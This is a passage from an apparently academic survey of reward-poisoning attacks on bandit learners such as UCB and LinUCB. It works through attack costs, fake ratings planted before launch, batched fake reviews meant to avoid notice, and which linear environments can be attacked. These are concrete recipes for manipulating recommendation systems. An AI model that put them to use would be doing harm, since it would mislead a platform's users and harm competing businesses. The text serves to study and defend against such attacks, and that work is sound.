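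A larger ρ raises the cost of promotion and lowers the cost of suppression. Their sum is smallest at ρ = √(R(T)/T), where it equals 2√(T × R(T)). If the learner's regret is √T, which is 1,000 over a million rounds, the attacker raises the target's rewards by 0.032 at a total cost of at most about 63,000. This bound grows as T^(3/4), which is sublinear.

The regret guarantee has to hold for all problems at once, because ρ changes with T. Logarithmic guarantees contain a factor of 1/Δ, and the attacker has made the gap Δ equal to ρ, which is tiny, so it would be wrong to put log T into the formula and conclude that the cost is of order √(T log T).

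For UCB we can count the choices directly. The rivals' averages are exactly 0 and the target's is exactly ρ, so UCB stops trying a rival after about 9σ² log T/ρ² tries. With K arms,

cost ≤ ρT + 9σ²(K − 1) log T / ρ².

This is smallest when ρ = (18σ²(K − 1) log T / T)^(1/3), which gives a cost of order T^(2/3)(K log T)^(1/3). With ten arms, σ = 0.5 and a million rounds, ρ is 0.082. The attack cost is about 82,400 for promotion and at most 41,200 for suppression. Reporting 1 for the target every time would bring the cost to nearly a million.

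When rewards can only be 0 or 1, the attacker cannot report 0.082. He can instead change a random 8.2% of the target arm's zeros to ones, which alters the rewards by the same amount on average but adds some noise to the target's score.

Ma and Zhou prove the general version for learners built for arbitrary loss sequences. Their attacker reports the worst possible loss for every other arm and keeps the target's loss in round t at least t^(α+s−1) below that, where T^α is the order of the learner's regret and the attacker chooses s. The gap shrinks with t and does not depend on T, so the attacker does not need to know T. A larger s reduces the number of non-target choices, which is of order T^(1−s), but increases the total change to the target's losses, which can reach order T^(α+s). The two orders are equal when s = (1 − α)/2, which makes the cost of order T^((1+α)/2). This is √(T × T^α), as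 in the calculation above. For a learner with square-root regret, the cost is of order T^(3/4).

### Fake records planted before launch

An attacker who slightly changes the target's rating in every round needs constant access to the rewards. In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues studied an attacker who acts only once, by adding fake but valid ratings to the learner's log before launch. He can see the genuine ratings in the log, and he knows the algorithm, the rating scale and T, which counts both the log and the live rounds. His cost is the number of fake records. The attack on UCB is meant to make the learner pick the target in every live round, with probability at least 1 − δ.

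The plan has the same two parts as the online attack. The attacker gives the target enough top ratings to keep its average above ρ until the end of the run. If the target's genuine ratings are all 0, he needs about ρT/(1 − ρ) top ratings, because up to T genuine ones will dilute them. He also gives each rival about 9σ² log T/ρ² bottom ratings, which lower its average and shrink its exploration bonus below ρ.

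For a target close to the bottom of a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest total is, to leading order,

3 × (9σ²(K − 1) T² log T / 4)^(1/3).

With K = 10, σ = 0.5 and T = 1,000,000, this gives about 124,000 fake records, the figure in the comparison with Thompson sampling. The target gets 82,400 top ratings and each of the nine rivals gets about 4,600 bottom ratings. With the lower-order terms included, the published construction needs about 127,000 records. The fake records make up 12% of all rounds, even though the cost is formally sublinear.

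| Horizon T | Fake records | Share of T |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ | 25,000 | 25% |
| 10⁶ | 124,000 | 12% |
| 10⁸ | 2.9 million | 2.9% |
| 10¹⁰ | 68 million | 0.7% |

A hundredfold increase in the horizon cuts the share by only a factor of about four. So for a service with a few million users, the o(T) criterion is a poor guide to whether the attack is practical.

### Why two thirds of the budget goes to the target

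The lower bound comes from looking at the final round. Suppose the attack has worked, so that UCB has picked the target in every live round, and write n for the number of fake target records and m for the number of fake records on all the rivals together. By the last round about T genuine ratings have diluted the n top ratings, so the target's score is at most about n/T above the bottom, plus terms that are small by comparison. UCB still prefers the target, so no rival's score is higher. A rival's average is at least 0, which means that its bonus alone must be no more than n/T. Each rival therefore has at least 9σ² log T × (T/n)² records. Adding up over the rivals gives

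n² × m ≥ 9σ²(K − 1) T² log T.

For a fixed total n + m, the product n²m is largest when n = 2m. To satisfy the inequality, the total must therefore be at least the value given by the formula in the previous subsection, and an attack at that minimum must put two thirds of its records on the target. Zeng and colleagues prove both statements up to factors that tend to 1 as T grows, with probability at least 1 − δ − 1/T.

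However, moderate departures from the optimal split add few records. In the worked case, an even split between target and rivals would need 131,000 records, 6% more than the minimum. Putting 90% on the target would take 151,000, while putting only 10% on it would take 314,000. An attacker who isn't sure of the numbers should therefore err towards promoting the target. Someone checking a log for fraud can expect many favorable ratings on the target if it really is near the bottom and the attack used close to the minimum number of records, but the target's share may not be exactly two thirds.

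Roughly the same argument applies to the online attacker. If the rivals' true means are well above the lowest valid reward, he has to remove nearly all of the reward from each try that UCB requires, so his cost is also at least of order T^(2/3)(K log T)^(1/3).

### How near the bottom is near

Let h be the height of the target's true mean above the bottom. Zeng and colleagues show that the cost of any successful attack of this kind is at least of order

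K log T / max(h, b)², with b = (K log T / T)^(1/3).

When h is well above the boundary scale b, suppression alone is enough, and the cost is of order K log T for a fixed h. When h is well below b, promotion becomes necessary, and the cost is of order T^(2/3)(K log T)^(1/3). With ten arms and a million rounds, b is about 0.05. It shrinks as T grows, so any positive target mean eventually exceeds it. For a film that 1.6% of raters like, this happens at about 40 million rounds.

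The upper bound has the same form, but replaces h with the attacker's cautious estimate of the target's height, which is the target's average minus two confidence radii. The two bounds match only if this estimate is within a constant factor of the true height, and with a short log it usually isn't. With five genuine ratings, σ = 0.5, K = 10 and δ = 0.05, one radius is 0.98, so the estimate is always 0. The attacker would then plant about 127,000 records even for a target whose mean is 0.5. If he knew the mean, about 1,100 would be enough. He would need about 130 genuine ratings averaging 0.5 before his estimate rose above 0.

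The observation-free attack by Xu and colleagues also uses only valid rewards. Its cost against UCB is of order K log T/μ_target², which exceeds the cost of planted records when the target arm's mean reward, μ_target, is near 0. The cost stops being sublinear when μ_target falls to about √(K log T / T), which is 0.012 with ten arms and a million rounds, and the formula is undefined when μ_target is 0.

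### The film experiment

Zeng and colleagues also ran their MovieLens test on UCB. They counted ratings of four stars or more as 1 and the rest as 0, and treated each film as an arm whose mean reward was the share of its ratings that were 1. The target was *Glitter*, with 11 positive ratings out of 669, and the other arms were the films with the most ratings. Each film started with five genuine ratings, and σ was 0.5.

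UCB picked *Glitter* in every live round, in every repeat and at every horizon and number of films they tried. They again compared this with the attacker who reports 0 for every other film. Under that attack, with a million rounds and ten films, UCB still spent nearly half of its rounds on other films, and the share rose with the number of films. The direct calculation in the first table gives 48% for a target with this mean. This attacker has to intervene in each of those rounds, so he changes several times as many ratings as the other attacker plants. The attack by Xu and colleagues did better than plain suppression in principle, but for targets close to the bottom it either needed more corrupted rounds than the run contained or failed to get the target picked every time.

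The comparison shows that suppression works poorly for this target, but it doesn't show that the winning attack would go unnoticed. The genuine log has 50 records, five ratings for each of ten films, and the attacker adds about 127,000, so more than 99.9% of the resulting log is fake. Zeng and colleagues say that their learner treats all its initial data as genuine. A larger genuine log would make averages harder to shift, but it would also make the rivals' bonuses smaller from the start, so the attack cost could rise or fall.

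### Fake records while the learner runs

In the 2025 work by Zeng and colleagues, the attacker acts during the run instead, and the target's mean is some way above the lowest possible rating. Against UCB, the attacker waits for the usual log T/δ₀² tries, then adds ratings of the lowest possible value to a rival until its average is at least 3σδ₀ below a cautious estimate of the target's mean. UCB then does not choose the rival again until at least round exp(N δ₀²), where N is the rival's number of records. With δ₀ = 0.2 and a million rounds, the wait is 346 tries, and every 58 further records multiply exp(N δ₀²) by ten.

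The number of fake ratings the attacker needs follows from the averages. If rival A has 1,000 genuine ratings with an average of 0.8, then 1,000 zeros bring the average down to 0.4. The attacker can use a more natural mixture of ratings, but if they average 0.2, he needs 2,000 of them to reach 0.4.

A site might notice a thousand bad reviews arriving together, so the paper includes a version that adds at most f ratings per batch and pauses between batches. The pause is short enough that the rival's slowly growing bonus cannot overtake the target before the next batch. In a test on ten films over a million rounds, with batches of at most ten, both versions got the target picked 99.68% of the time. Nearly all of the remaining 0.32% is the waiting period, in which nine rivals are tried 346 times each, or 3,114 rounds in total. The same fake ratings added at random times got the target picked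 only 0.02% of the time.

### Suppression-bounded learners

To cover other algorithms, Zeng and colleagues define the class of suppression-bounded learners. A learner belongs to this class if there is a number B, depending on the arm, the current round t, the horizon and δ, such that the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ: if the arm's average stays below the highest average in every round after t, the learner picks the arm at most B more times. This class restricts only how often the learner returns to such an arm, unlike Xu and colleagues' mean-based class, which restricts how a learner may compute its choices.

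The bound is derived differently for each of the three standard learners. Here g is the gap the attacker keeps between the two averages, and E is the expected number of epsilon-greedy's remaining random visits to the arm.

| Learner | Why it stops returning | Further picks, at most |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | The bonus falls below the gap | 9σ² log T / g², less the tries already made |
| Thompson sampling | Draws that bridge the gap become rare | of order log(KT/δ) / g² |
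| Epsilon-greedy | Only random choices can land on the arm | E + √(2E log(1/δ)) + ⅓ log(1/δ) |

With σ = 0.5, a million rounds and a gap of 0.1, the limit for UCB is about 3,100 tries in total. For epsilon-greedy with E = 14 and δ = 0.05, it is about 24.

The definition is flawed because it only requires the arm's average to be lower, while the limits for UCB and Thompson sampling depend on how much lower it is. If one arm always gives 0.5 and another always gives 0.4999, UCB picks the worse arm in about 49% of a million rounds, even though its average is always lower. UCB therefore usefully belongs to the class only when the bound includes the gap g, as it does in the paper's appendix. Epsilon-greedy meets the definition as written.

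For any suppression-bounded learner, the number of bottom ratings that the attacker needs for a rival is about

(rival's mean − target's mean) / (target's mean − bottom) × (genuine ratings so far + B),

with extra allowances for estimation error. The cost is thus sublinear whenever the genuine ratings and B are. The theorem also requires the target's mean to exceed the bottom by three confidence radii for a single rating. With σ = 0.5, ten arms and δ = 0.05 that is 5.4, which no target on a scale from 0 to 1 can satisfy. For UCB the paper relaxes a similar condition so that it need hold only when the attacker acts, by which time the learner may have tried the target thousands of times and the radius is small.

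The 2026 work drops this condition by adding promotion. If A is the total number of genuine ratings and further picks across all rivals, the attacker plants on the order of √(T × A) fake records before launch. A plays the same role here as regret does in the online calculation. For epsilon-greedy with an exploration rate of cK/t, A is of order K log T, so the number of fake records is of order √(TK log T).

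The same substitution would be a mistake for UCB. In the worked case it would give about 24,000 records, far below the 124,000 that the paper's lower bound requires. The gap between the averages is of order ρ, so UCB picks each rival on the order of log T/ρ² more times. If each of these picks might bring a top rating, the attacker needs about 1/ρ bottom ratings to offset it. The attacker's total is then of order ρT + K log T/ρ³, which has a minimum of order T^(3/4)(K log T)^(1/4). This matches √(T × regret) for a regret of √(KT log T). The general method still works for UCB, but it needs more fake records than the attack designed for UCB because it does not use them to shrink the rivals' bonuses.

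All of these results assume that a suppressed restaurant gets new genuine ratings only when the app recommends it. But some diners will find restaurant A on their own and rate it. Zeng and colleagues (2025) show that the attacker can add the number of such ratings to B. If that number grows more slowly than T, the attack stays sublinear. If a fixed share of diners rate A this way, the attacker may have to keep adding fake ratings in proportion to T.

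## Which linear bandits can be attacked

In a linear bandit, a false reward on one arm also shifts the learner's estimates of the others. An attacker with a sublinear budget therefore cannot achieve some targets, at least when the learner uses the parameter that the arms share.

### The linear bandit and LinUCB

In a linear bandit, each arm has a list of d numbers, called its feature vector x. The arm's mean reward is x · θ, the inner product of x with a parameter vector θ that all arms share. The learner knows the feature vectors but not θ. Recommendation and advertising systems often use such models.

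Wang and colleagues' paper on linear bandits gives a three-arm example that fits the restaurant app. The first feature is how much spicier a restaurant's food is than average, and the second is how formal the restaurant is. If θ = (1, 1), diners like both spice and formality. Ratings in this example can take any value, and the owner of C is again the attacker.

| Restaurant | Feature vector | Mean rating when θ = (1, 1) |
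|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 3 |
| B | (−1, 2) | 1 |
| C | (0, 1) | 1 |

The vectors of A and B add up to (0, 4), which is four times the vector of C. So for any θ, C's mean rating is a quarter of the sum of A's and B's. Once the app has learned that A averages 3 and B averages 1, it can calculate that C averages 1, even if it has never sent anyone there.

LinUCB is the version of UCB that uses this information. It keeps a matrix V, which records how much it has explored in each direction, and an estimate of θ:

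V = λI + Σ x xᵀ,  θ̂ = V⁻¹ Σ x r.

The sums run over all past rounds, with x the vector of the chosen arm and r the reward that the learner received. The constant λ > 0 keeps the estimate small while there is little data. LinUCB then picks the arm with the highest score,

x · θ̂ + α √(xᵀ V⁻¹ x),

where α grows roughly as √(d log t). The second term is the exploration bonus. If each arm had a feature of its own, the bonus would be α/√(N + λ) after N tries, much like UCB's. With shared features, an arm's bonus also shrinks when the learner tries similar arms. After 50 recommendations each of A and B, and with a small λ, the bonus is about 0.14α for A and B and 0.05α for C. LinUCB is more certain about C than about either restaurant it has tried.

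If the mean rewards fit some θ of at most a given length, LinUCB's regret is guaranteed to be at most of order d√T log T.

### Attackable and robust environments

Wang and colleagues define attackability for an environment, which consists of the feature vectors, the true parameter θ and the target arm. An environment is attackable if, for every no-regret learner, there is an efficient attack that succeeds with high probability for every large enough T. *Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) credits them with introducing the term.

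In an attackable environment, every learner with low regret is vulnerable to some efficient attack, which may depend on the learner. An environment that is not attackable is called intrinsically robust, but this only means that at least one no-regret learner resists every efficient attack. Other learners in the same environment may still be easy to steer.

Plain UCB is an example. It ignores the features and keeps a separate average for each restaurant. It is still a no-regret learner here, because a linear bandit with a fixed set of arms is also an ordinary bandit. With σ = 0.5 and a million rounds, the owner of C can subtract about 7.6 from A's first rating and 5.6 from B's, a total change of about 13, and UCB then sends nearly everyone to C. The same environment is robust when the learner is LinUCB.

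The false ratings in this attack don't fit a linear model. C's reported mean is 1, so A's and B's should add up to 4, but both are far below zero. UCB can't detect this inconsistency because it doesn't use the features. Liu and Shroff proved that an attacker can steer any learner that has logarithmic regret on every ordinary bandit, and their theorem applies to UCB here whatever the features are. The theorem doesn't cover LinUCB because LinUCB's guarantee holds only for rewards that fit a shared parameter.

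### The attacker's optimisation problem

To use the regret guarantee of a learner like LinUCB, the attacker needs false rewards that do fit a parameter. He looks for a false parameter φ under which the target is the best arm. He also wants φ to give the target its true mean, so that he can leave the target's rewards alone. The best choice of φ solves this problem:

maximise ε over ε and φ, subject to

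- target · φ = target · θ,
- x · φ ≤ target · φ − ε for every other arm x,
- ‖φ‖ ≤ 1.

The largest possible ε is the attackability index, ε*. Wang and colleagues prove that the environment is attackable if and only if ε* > 0. They write φ as the sum of a part along the target's vector and a part perpendicular to it. The first condition fixes the part along the target, so the attacker chooses only the perpendicular part. Finding ε* is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly.

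The last condition limits the length of φ, which keeps the false rewards on the same scale as the true ones. Wang and colleagues assume that θ and all feature vectors have length at most 1. The vectors in the example are longer, but a footnote in the paper suggests dividing every number by 10, which does not change the sign of ε* in the three-arm case.

In the example, φ has to give C a mean of 1, so φ = (s, 1) for some number s. A's false mean is then 2 + s and B's is 2 − s. If the owner makes diners seem to dislike spicy food, A looks worse and B looks better by the same amount. The two always add up to 4, so at least one of them is 2 or more. The best the owner can do is s = 0, where both are 2, and

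ε* = 1 − 2 = −1.

He could lower A and B together only by making formality look less attractive, which would also lower his own restaurant's rating.

Without B, the owner can choose s = −2. A's false mean is then 0 and C's is 1, which gives him a margin of 1. (Wang and colleagues give −1 for A in their conference slides, which appears to be an arithmetic error.) Having B on the list is enough to protect A from the owner of C, even though B is no better than C and is never the best restaurant.

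In the two-restaurant case, whether the owner can succeed depends partly on how long a parameter the model allows. If we divide all numbers by 10, as the footnote suggests, s can go down to about −9.9 before φ becomes too long. If we instead scale θ to have length exactly 1, s cannot go below −1. A's false mean then falls only to 1, which ties with C, so ε* is 0.

Whether an environment is robust also depends on the target. Suppose the attacker doesn't own C and only wants to harm the app. He can choose B as the target and φ = (−1, 0), which gives B its true mean of 1, C a mean of 0 and A a mean of −1. The environment is attackable with this target. Each diner sent to B instead of A loses 2, as much as one sent to C. The app can therefore suffer linear regret even though the geometry makes C hard to promote.

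### When the index is positive

If ε* > 0, an attacker who knows θ can solve the program and use the solution φ. The attacker does nothing when the learner picks the target, and subtracts x · (θ − φ) from the reward when the learner picks another arm x. Wang and colleagues call this the oracle null-space attack because θ − φ is orthogonal to the target.

The learner now receives rewards from a linear bandit with the parameter φ, where the target leads every other arm by at least ε*. As in an ordinary bandit, a learner with a regret of at most R(T) then makes at most R(T)/ε* non-target choices, whichever algorithm it uses. All vectors have length at most 1, so each change to the mean reward is at most 2, and

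expected cost ≤ 2 R(T)/ε*.

In the two-restaurant case, suppose the learner's regret is at most √T, which is 1,000 over a million rounds. With φ = (−2, 1), the owner has a margin of 1 and changes each of A's ratings by 3, so the total cost is at most 3,000.

In the published version of the attack, the attacker replaces each non-target reward with x · φ plus his own random noise, so that the rewards do not look suspiciously constant. The attack would cost less if he instead shifted the true reward by a constant, because the original noise would remain and add nothing to the cost.

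### Why LinUCB resists when the index is negative

We can show that an environment is robust by finding one no-regret learner that resists attack in it. Wang and colleagues show that LinUCB does, without any special defence.

For the three restaurants, a short calculation that isn't in the paper shows why. C's vector is a quarter of the sum of A's and B's. C's estimated rating is therefore a quarter of the sum of their estimated ratings. By the triangle inequality, C's bonus is at most a quarter of the sum of their bonuses. Adding the two gives

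score of C ≤ (score of A + score of B) / 4 ≤ half the higher of the two scores.

If A or B has a positive score, C's score is lower than the higher of their two scores, so LinUCB does not pick C. It picks C only when neither A nor B has a positive score, and then C's estimated rating must be negative. This holds in every round, whatever the attacker has reported.

The owner therefore has to push the estimate of C's rating from 1 to below 0. Suppose that the attack has worked so far, so that LinUCB has picked C N times, with N close to T, and has received about N genuine ratings of C with an average of 1. By the least-squares formula for these three vectors, a total change of S, spread over the ratings of any of the restaurants, can move C's estimated rating by at most about 4S/N. With a million rounds and a total change of 10,000, that is 0.04. The estimate stays near 1, so LinUCB would have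 stopped picking C long before reaching N picks. To bring the estimate below 0, the owner needs a total change of at least about N/4, which grows in proportion to T.

The owner could succeed by lowering every rating of C by slightly more than 1, and those of A and B to match. Formality would then seem to put diners off, and C would look like the least bad choice. The attack cost would exceed a million over a million rounds.

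The published proof uses the same two facts to cover all sets of arms. It assumes an efficient attack on LinUCB exists and analyzes a late round in which LinUCB picks the target.

1. The learner has received T − o(T) rewards from the target. The attacker's changes add up to o(T), so they can shift the target's estimated reward only by an amount that tends to zero.
2. The target's bonus shrinks as √(log T / T) and also tends to zero.
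3. LinUCB picked the target, so no other arm had a higher score. Each other arm's score is at least its estimated reward.

Let φ be the vector whose component along the target matches that of the true θ and whose component orthogonal to the target matches that of LinUCB's estimate. In the limit, no arm has a higher reward under φ than the target, so φ satisfies the attacker's conditions with ε = 0, which contradicts ε* < 0. To ensure that φ also meets the length limit, Wang and colleagues choose λ large enough to keep the length of LinUCB's estimate below 1.

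LinUCB's resistance depends on the rewards being linear in the features. Suppose they are not, and that without any attacker A and B have mean reward 0 while C has mean reward 1. LinUCB's estimates for A and B stay close to 0, and their bonuses keep at least one of their scores positive, so it almost never picks C and loses 1 in nearly every round. Plain UCB would find C easily. A learner cannot distinguish this situation from an attack that changes the observed rewards of A and B to 0, so the assumption of linearity that protects LinUCB from the owner of C also prevents it from finding C when C is the best.

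### A plain reading of ε*

The program is easier to interpret if we set the length limit aside and look at weighted averages of the non-target arms' vectors. Suppose one such average, with weights that are at least 0 and add up to 1, is c times the target's vector for some number c. Let m be the target's true mean reward.

Under any φ that leaves the target's mean at m, the weighted average of the other arms' rewards is cm. At least one of them must be as large as the average, so the target's margin is at most

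m − cm = (1 − c) m.

Every such weighting gives a limit of this form, and the smallest of these limits equals ε* by linear programming duality. If no weighted average of the other arms lies on the line through the target's vector, only the length of φ limits the margin the attacker can achieve.

The target is therefore protected when a weighted average of the other arms equals c times the target and (1 − c) m is negative. This happens when the target's reward m is positive and c > 1, or when m is negative and c < 1. In both cases, the weighted average has a higher reward than the target. The theorem also counts the target as protected when (1 − c) m is zero, because ε* is then at most zero.

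In the example, the equal blend of A and B is (0, 2), so c = 2. No other blend lies on the line through C, so ε* = −m for every θ. The answer depends on whether diners like formality:

| θ | Mean ratings of A, B and C | ε* | By the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3, 1, 1 | −1 | robust |
| (1, 0) | 1, −1, 0 | 0 | robust |
| (2, −1) | 0, −4, −1 | 1 | attackable |

In the last row, diners dislike formality, and A and B are twice as formal as C. The owner only has to hide the diners' taste for spice. With φ = (0, −1), A and B both appear to have a mean of −2, and C keeps its mean of −1. The arms have the same features in all three rows, so the features alone do not determine whether an environment is attackable.

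The score argument for LinUCB also works for any such blend. LinUCB picks the target only if

(1 − c) × (target's estimated reward) ≥ (|c| − 1) × (target's bonus).

For the attack to succeed, the estimated reward must approach m and the bonus must approach 0. When (1 − c) m is negative, the left side ends up below the right side, so LinUCB stops picking the target. This gives a shorter proof for the case ε* < 0 when the length limit has no effect.

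Adding arms can only help the learner resist attack, because each one adds a condition that φ has to meet. An attacker who could remove a restaurant from the list might therefore make a robust environment attackable without changing any ratings.

### Arms of equal length

Many applications scale all feature vectors to the same length, as Wang and colleagues do in their simulations. In that case, an attacker can force any target whose mean reward is positive.

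A weighted average of distinct vectors of equal length is shorter than the vectors unless all the weight is on one of them. So if all arms differ, any weighted average of the other arms that lies on the target's line has c < 1, and (1 − c) m is positive whenever m is. The attacker can also meet the length limit by taking φ to be the part of θ that lies along the target. This φ is no longer than θ, and under it each other arm's reward is m times the cosine of its angle to the target, which is less than m.

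The margin can still be very small. Suppose the target has a mean of 0.5 and two other arms lie 10 degrees from it, one on each side. Then c = cos 10° ≈ 0.985 and ε* ≈ 0.0076. If the learner's regret is at most 1,000 over a million rounds, the guarantee allows about 130,000 non-target choices. So we can't conclude much about what the attacker can achieve in a million rounds just from knowing that the environment is attackable.

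Scaling the features therefore affects security. A target such as C is protected because its vector is short compared with those of its rivals. If the designer scaled all three vectors to length 1, the blend of A and B would shrink to (0, 0.89) and c would fall from 2 to 0.89. If C still had a positive mean under the rescaled model, its owner could force the learner to choose it. But rescaling each arm separately also changes the model, because rewards that are linear in the original features are usually not linear in the rescaled ones.

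### Ordinary bandits and the length limit

An ordinary bandit is a linear bandit in which each arm's vector has a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else. Wang and colleagues prove a corollary that any arm of such a bandit can be the target. Their proof lowers all the other arms' rewards by a "large enough" constant, which ignores the length limit in their own program.

The following check is not in the paper. With K arms and a target mean of m, the first condition uses up m of the length of φ. The attacker does best by spreading the remaining length evenly over the other K − 1 arms, which gives each of them a false mean of −√((1 − m²)/(K − 1)). The index is therefore

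ε* = m + √((1 − m²)/(K − 1)),

and it is positive only if m > −1/√K. With ten arms the threshold is about −0.32. A target with a mean of −0.5 has an index of about −0.21, and the program classifies it as robust.

We therefore need to either drop the corollary's length limit or require that the target's mean be above −1/√K. Ratings and clicks are never negative, so the corollary holds for them as it stands.

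The negative index has some basis, because it reflects a fact that a learner could use. If the squares of the ten means add up to at most 1, the other nine cannot all be below −0.5. A learner that relies on this fact can reject manipulated rewards that suggest otherwise. Plain UCB does not rely on it. Neither does LinUCB with a fixed λ, which keeps a separate average for each of these arms, as UCB does. The attacks of Jun and colleagues and Zuo depend on unlimited rewards, and an attacker with that power could steer both learners. The proof therefore needs a λ that keeps LinUCB's estimate within the sum-of-squares limit.

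### When the index is exactly zero

The theorem also classifies an environment as robust when ε* = 0, which appears to be wrong in some cases. The counterexample below is a direct calculation and does not come from the paper.

In the second row of the table, the three restaurants are the same and θ = (1, 0). Diners like spicy food and don't care about formality, so A has a mean of 1, B has −1 and C has 0. The index is 0. The owner of C reports ratings as if the parameter were (0, −ρ) for a small ρ > 0. C then appears to have a mean of −ρ, and A and B appear to have −2ρ, so C looks best by a margin of ρ. LinUCB's guarantee applies because these false ratings fit a shared parameter.

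The owner has to lower each of C's ratings by ρ, and each time the learner picks another restaurant, he changes that restaurant's rating by at most 1 + 2ρ.

If the owner balances these two costs, as for a target at the bottom of a rating scale, the total is of order T^(3/4), up to logarithms, when the learner's regret is of order √T. With R(T) = 1,000 and a million rounds, he lowers each of C's ratings by 0.032, and his total cost is at most about 65,000. LinUCB picks other restaurants in at most 3.2% of the rounds. With a hundred million rounds, his total cost is at most about 2% of T, and LinUCB picks other restaurants in at most 1% of the rounds.

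The argument covers every no-regret learner, as the definition requires. If a learner has no guarantee that holds for all parameters at once, the attacker can shrink ρ more slowly. The learner's regret is o(T) for any fixed ρ, so the attacker can wait until T is large enough before moving to a smaller ρ. Both parts of the cost are still o(T).

The attack works because the program is written for an attacker who leaves the target's mean unchanged. That assumption is reasonable for a change of fixed size, because its cost is proportional to T. A change that shrinks as T grows has a sublinear cost, but it can affect the outcome only if the index is already zero. If C's true mean is 1, a small change leaves its index close to −1.

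The proof loses this case in its final limit. Before taking the limit, Wang and colleagues have an inequality of the following form for each other arm x, where S is the total change to the rewards:

target's true mean > x · φ + (x's bonus − target's bonus) − 2S/T − (terms of order √(log T / T)).

They then let T grow and state that the subtracted terms vanish faster than x's bonus, which would leave a strict inequality and therefore a positive ε. This is true for the target's bonus and for the last terms, but not always for 2S/T. If LinUCB has picked the non-target arms M times, x's bonus is only guaranteed to be of order √(log T / M). In the attack above, S and M are both about T^(3/4), so the bonus shrinks roughly as T^(−3/8), while S/T shrinks only as T^(−1/4). At a million rounds, ignoring constants, the bonus is about 0.02 and 2S/T is about 0.13. The argument then gives only ε ≥ 0, which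 still contradicts a negative ε* but not ε* = 0.

The step does hold if the attacker's budget is at most of order √(T log T), because M is o(T) and the bonus is then larger than S/T. So LinUCB resists attacks with budgets of that size even when ε* = 0. A rough calculation suggests that steering LinUCB in the example has a cost of order T^(2/3), up to logarithms, since LinUCB needs only about log T/ρ² tries of the other restaurants to rule them out.

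*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to problems in which choices affect later situations. Its proof sketch rules out all efficient attacks when ε* < 0. When ε* = 0, it rules out only attacks of the kind the paper's program describes, which leave the target's mean unchanged, so it does not cover the attack above.

Some environments with an index of zero are robust. Let the arms be (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (0, 1), with the last as the target. The target is the midpoint of the other two, so c = 1 and ε* = 0 for every θ. Its estimated reward is always the average of the other two estimates, and its bonus is always smaller than the average of their bonuses. The target therefore never has the highest LinUCB score, and LinUCB never picks it, whatever rewards it observes. LinUCB loses nothing by this, because the midpoint can never be better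 than both of the other arms.

Without the length limit, these two examples cover all the possibilities at ε* = 0. If the target is a weighted average of the other arms, LinUCB resists the attack. Otherwise, the target's mean must be 0, and the attacker can force LinUCB to choose the target by shifting that mean slightly in the right direction. The "only if" part of the theorem therefore holds when ε* is negative, but when ε* = 0 it also requires the target to be a weighted average of the other arms.

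A mean of exactly 0 is rare in practice, but a mean close to 0 gives a similar attack cost at realistic horizons. If C's true mean were 0.01, ε* would be −0.01 and the environment would be robust under the theorem. The owner would have to lower C's ratings by 0.01 more than in the example above. Over a million rounds, this adds 10,000 to his cost and brings it to about 75,000, which is only about 15% more than in the environment on the boundary.

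## Attacking a linear bandit whose parameter is unknown

The oracle attack on a linear bandit needs a false parameter φ that leaves the target's mean unchanged. An attacker who doesn't know that mean cannot work out φ, or even tell whether a suitable φ exists. With separate arms, by contrast, the attacker can start lowering the other arms' rewards in the first round and leave a margin for error, because any target will look best if the other rewards are pushed low enough.

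He needs to know only the target's mean, m, though, because he knows the feature vectors and the program for ε* depends on θ only through m. In the three-restaurant app, where A is (1, 2), B is (−1, 2) and C is (0, 1), ε* equals −m, so the owner of C can succeed if C's mean is below 0 but not if it is above 0.

Even when a suitable φ exists, a guess at m may be useless. Wang and colleagues describe a variant in which B is close to (−1, 0). If B is (−0.9, 0) and m = 1, φ must be (s, 1) with s between −1.11 and −1. If m = 0.8, s must lie between −0.89 and −0.8, so no s works for both values of m.

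The owner also can't learn m just by watching. LinUCB would send nearly everyone to A, whose ratings average θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 3. That average is compatible with any value of θ₂, which is C's mean, so he would have to rely on the few diners whom LinUCB sends elsewhere while it explores.

### The two-stage attack

Wang and colleagues solve this by making the learner collect the data that the attacker needs.

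1. Before the first round, the attacker looks for the parameter θ₀ that gives the target the largest lead over every other arm, regardless of the true rewards. If no parameter gives it a lead, he gives up at no cost. This happens when the target is a weighted average of the other arms.
2. For T₁ rounds, he replaces every reward, including the target's, with one generated from θ₀ plus noise. The target looks best, so LinUCB picks it in all but about √T₁ of these rounds, and the attacker sees its genuine reward each time.
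3. He averages the genuine rewards to estimate m and solves the program with this estimate. If the resulting index is zero or negative, he gives up.
4. Otherwise he uses the φ that the program returns. From then on he replaces the rewards of the other arms with ones generated from φ and, with one exception, leaves the target's rewards alone.

Suppose the app lists only A and C, so the owner of C can succeed, and parameters may have length up to 2.24, just enough to allow φ = (−2, 1). The invented parameter θ₀ is (−1.58, −1.58), as if diners disliked both spice and formality, so C appears to have a mean of −1.58 and A a mean of −4.74. If T₁ is 1,000 and LinUCB sends 980 of those diners to C, the owner changes the ratings by about 2,700 in total. He has also seen 980 genuine ratings of C, which average close to 1. The program gives him a φ close to (−2, 1), under which A has a mean of about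 0.

When B is also on the list, the first stage works in much the same way, but the program returns an index of about −1, and the owner gives up after spending a little over 3,000.

### The one-off compensation

When the second stage begins, LinUCB has 980 ratings of C that average −1.58, while C's new ratings will average 1. The attacker corrects this in one step. The first time LinUCB picks the target in the second stage, he reports

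n × (target · φ − target · θ₀) + target · φ,

plus noise, where n is the number of times LinUCB picked the target in the first stage. LinUCB uses an arm's rewards only through their sum, so the n + 1 ratings now have the same effect as if they had all come from φ.

In the example, the correction is a single rating of about 2,500. Undoing the false ratings of C adds about as much to the attack cost as creating them did, which doubles the cost of the first stage but does not change its order. The correction works only if the app accepts a rating so far out of range and weights every round equally. For a learner that re-estimated the parameter from only recent data, it would be an enormous outlier.

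### When the test gives the wrong answer

The attacker's estimate of m is off by about 1/√T₁ when the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so he can misjudge an environment whose index is close to zero. Suppose the app lists all three restaurants and θ = (1, 0.02). C's mean is 0.02, ε* is −0.02, and the environment is robust. After 1,000 genuine ratings, the standard error is about 0.03, so his estimate of C's mean is negative in roughly one run in four.

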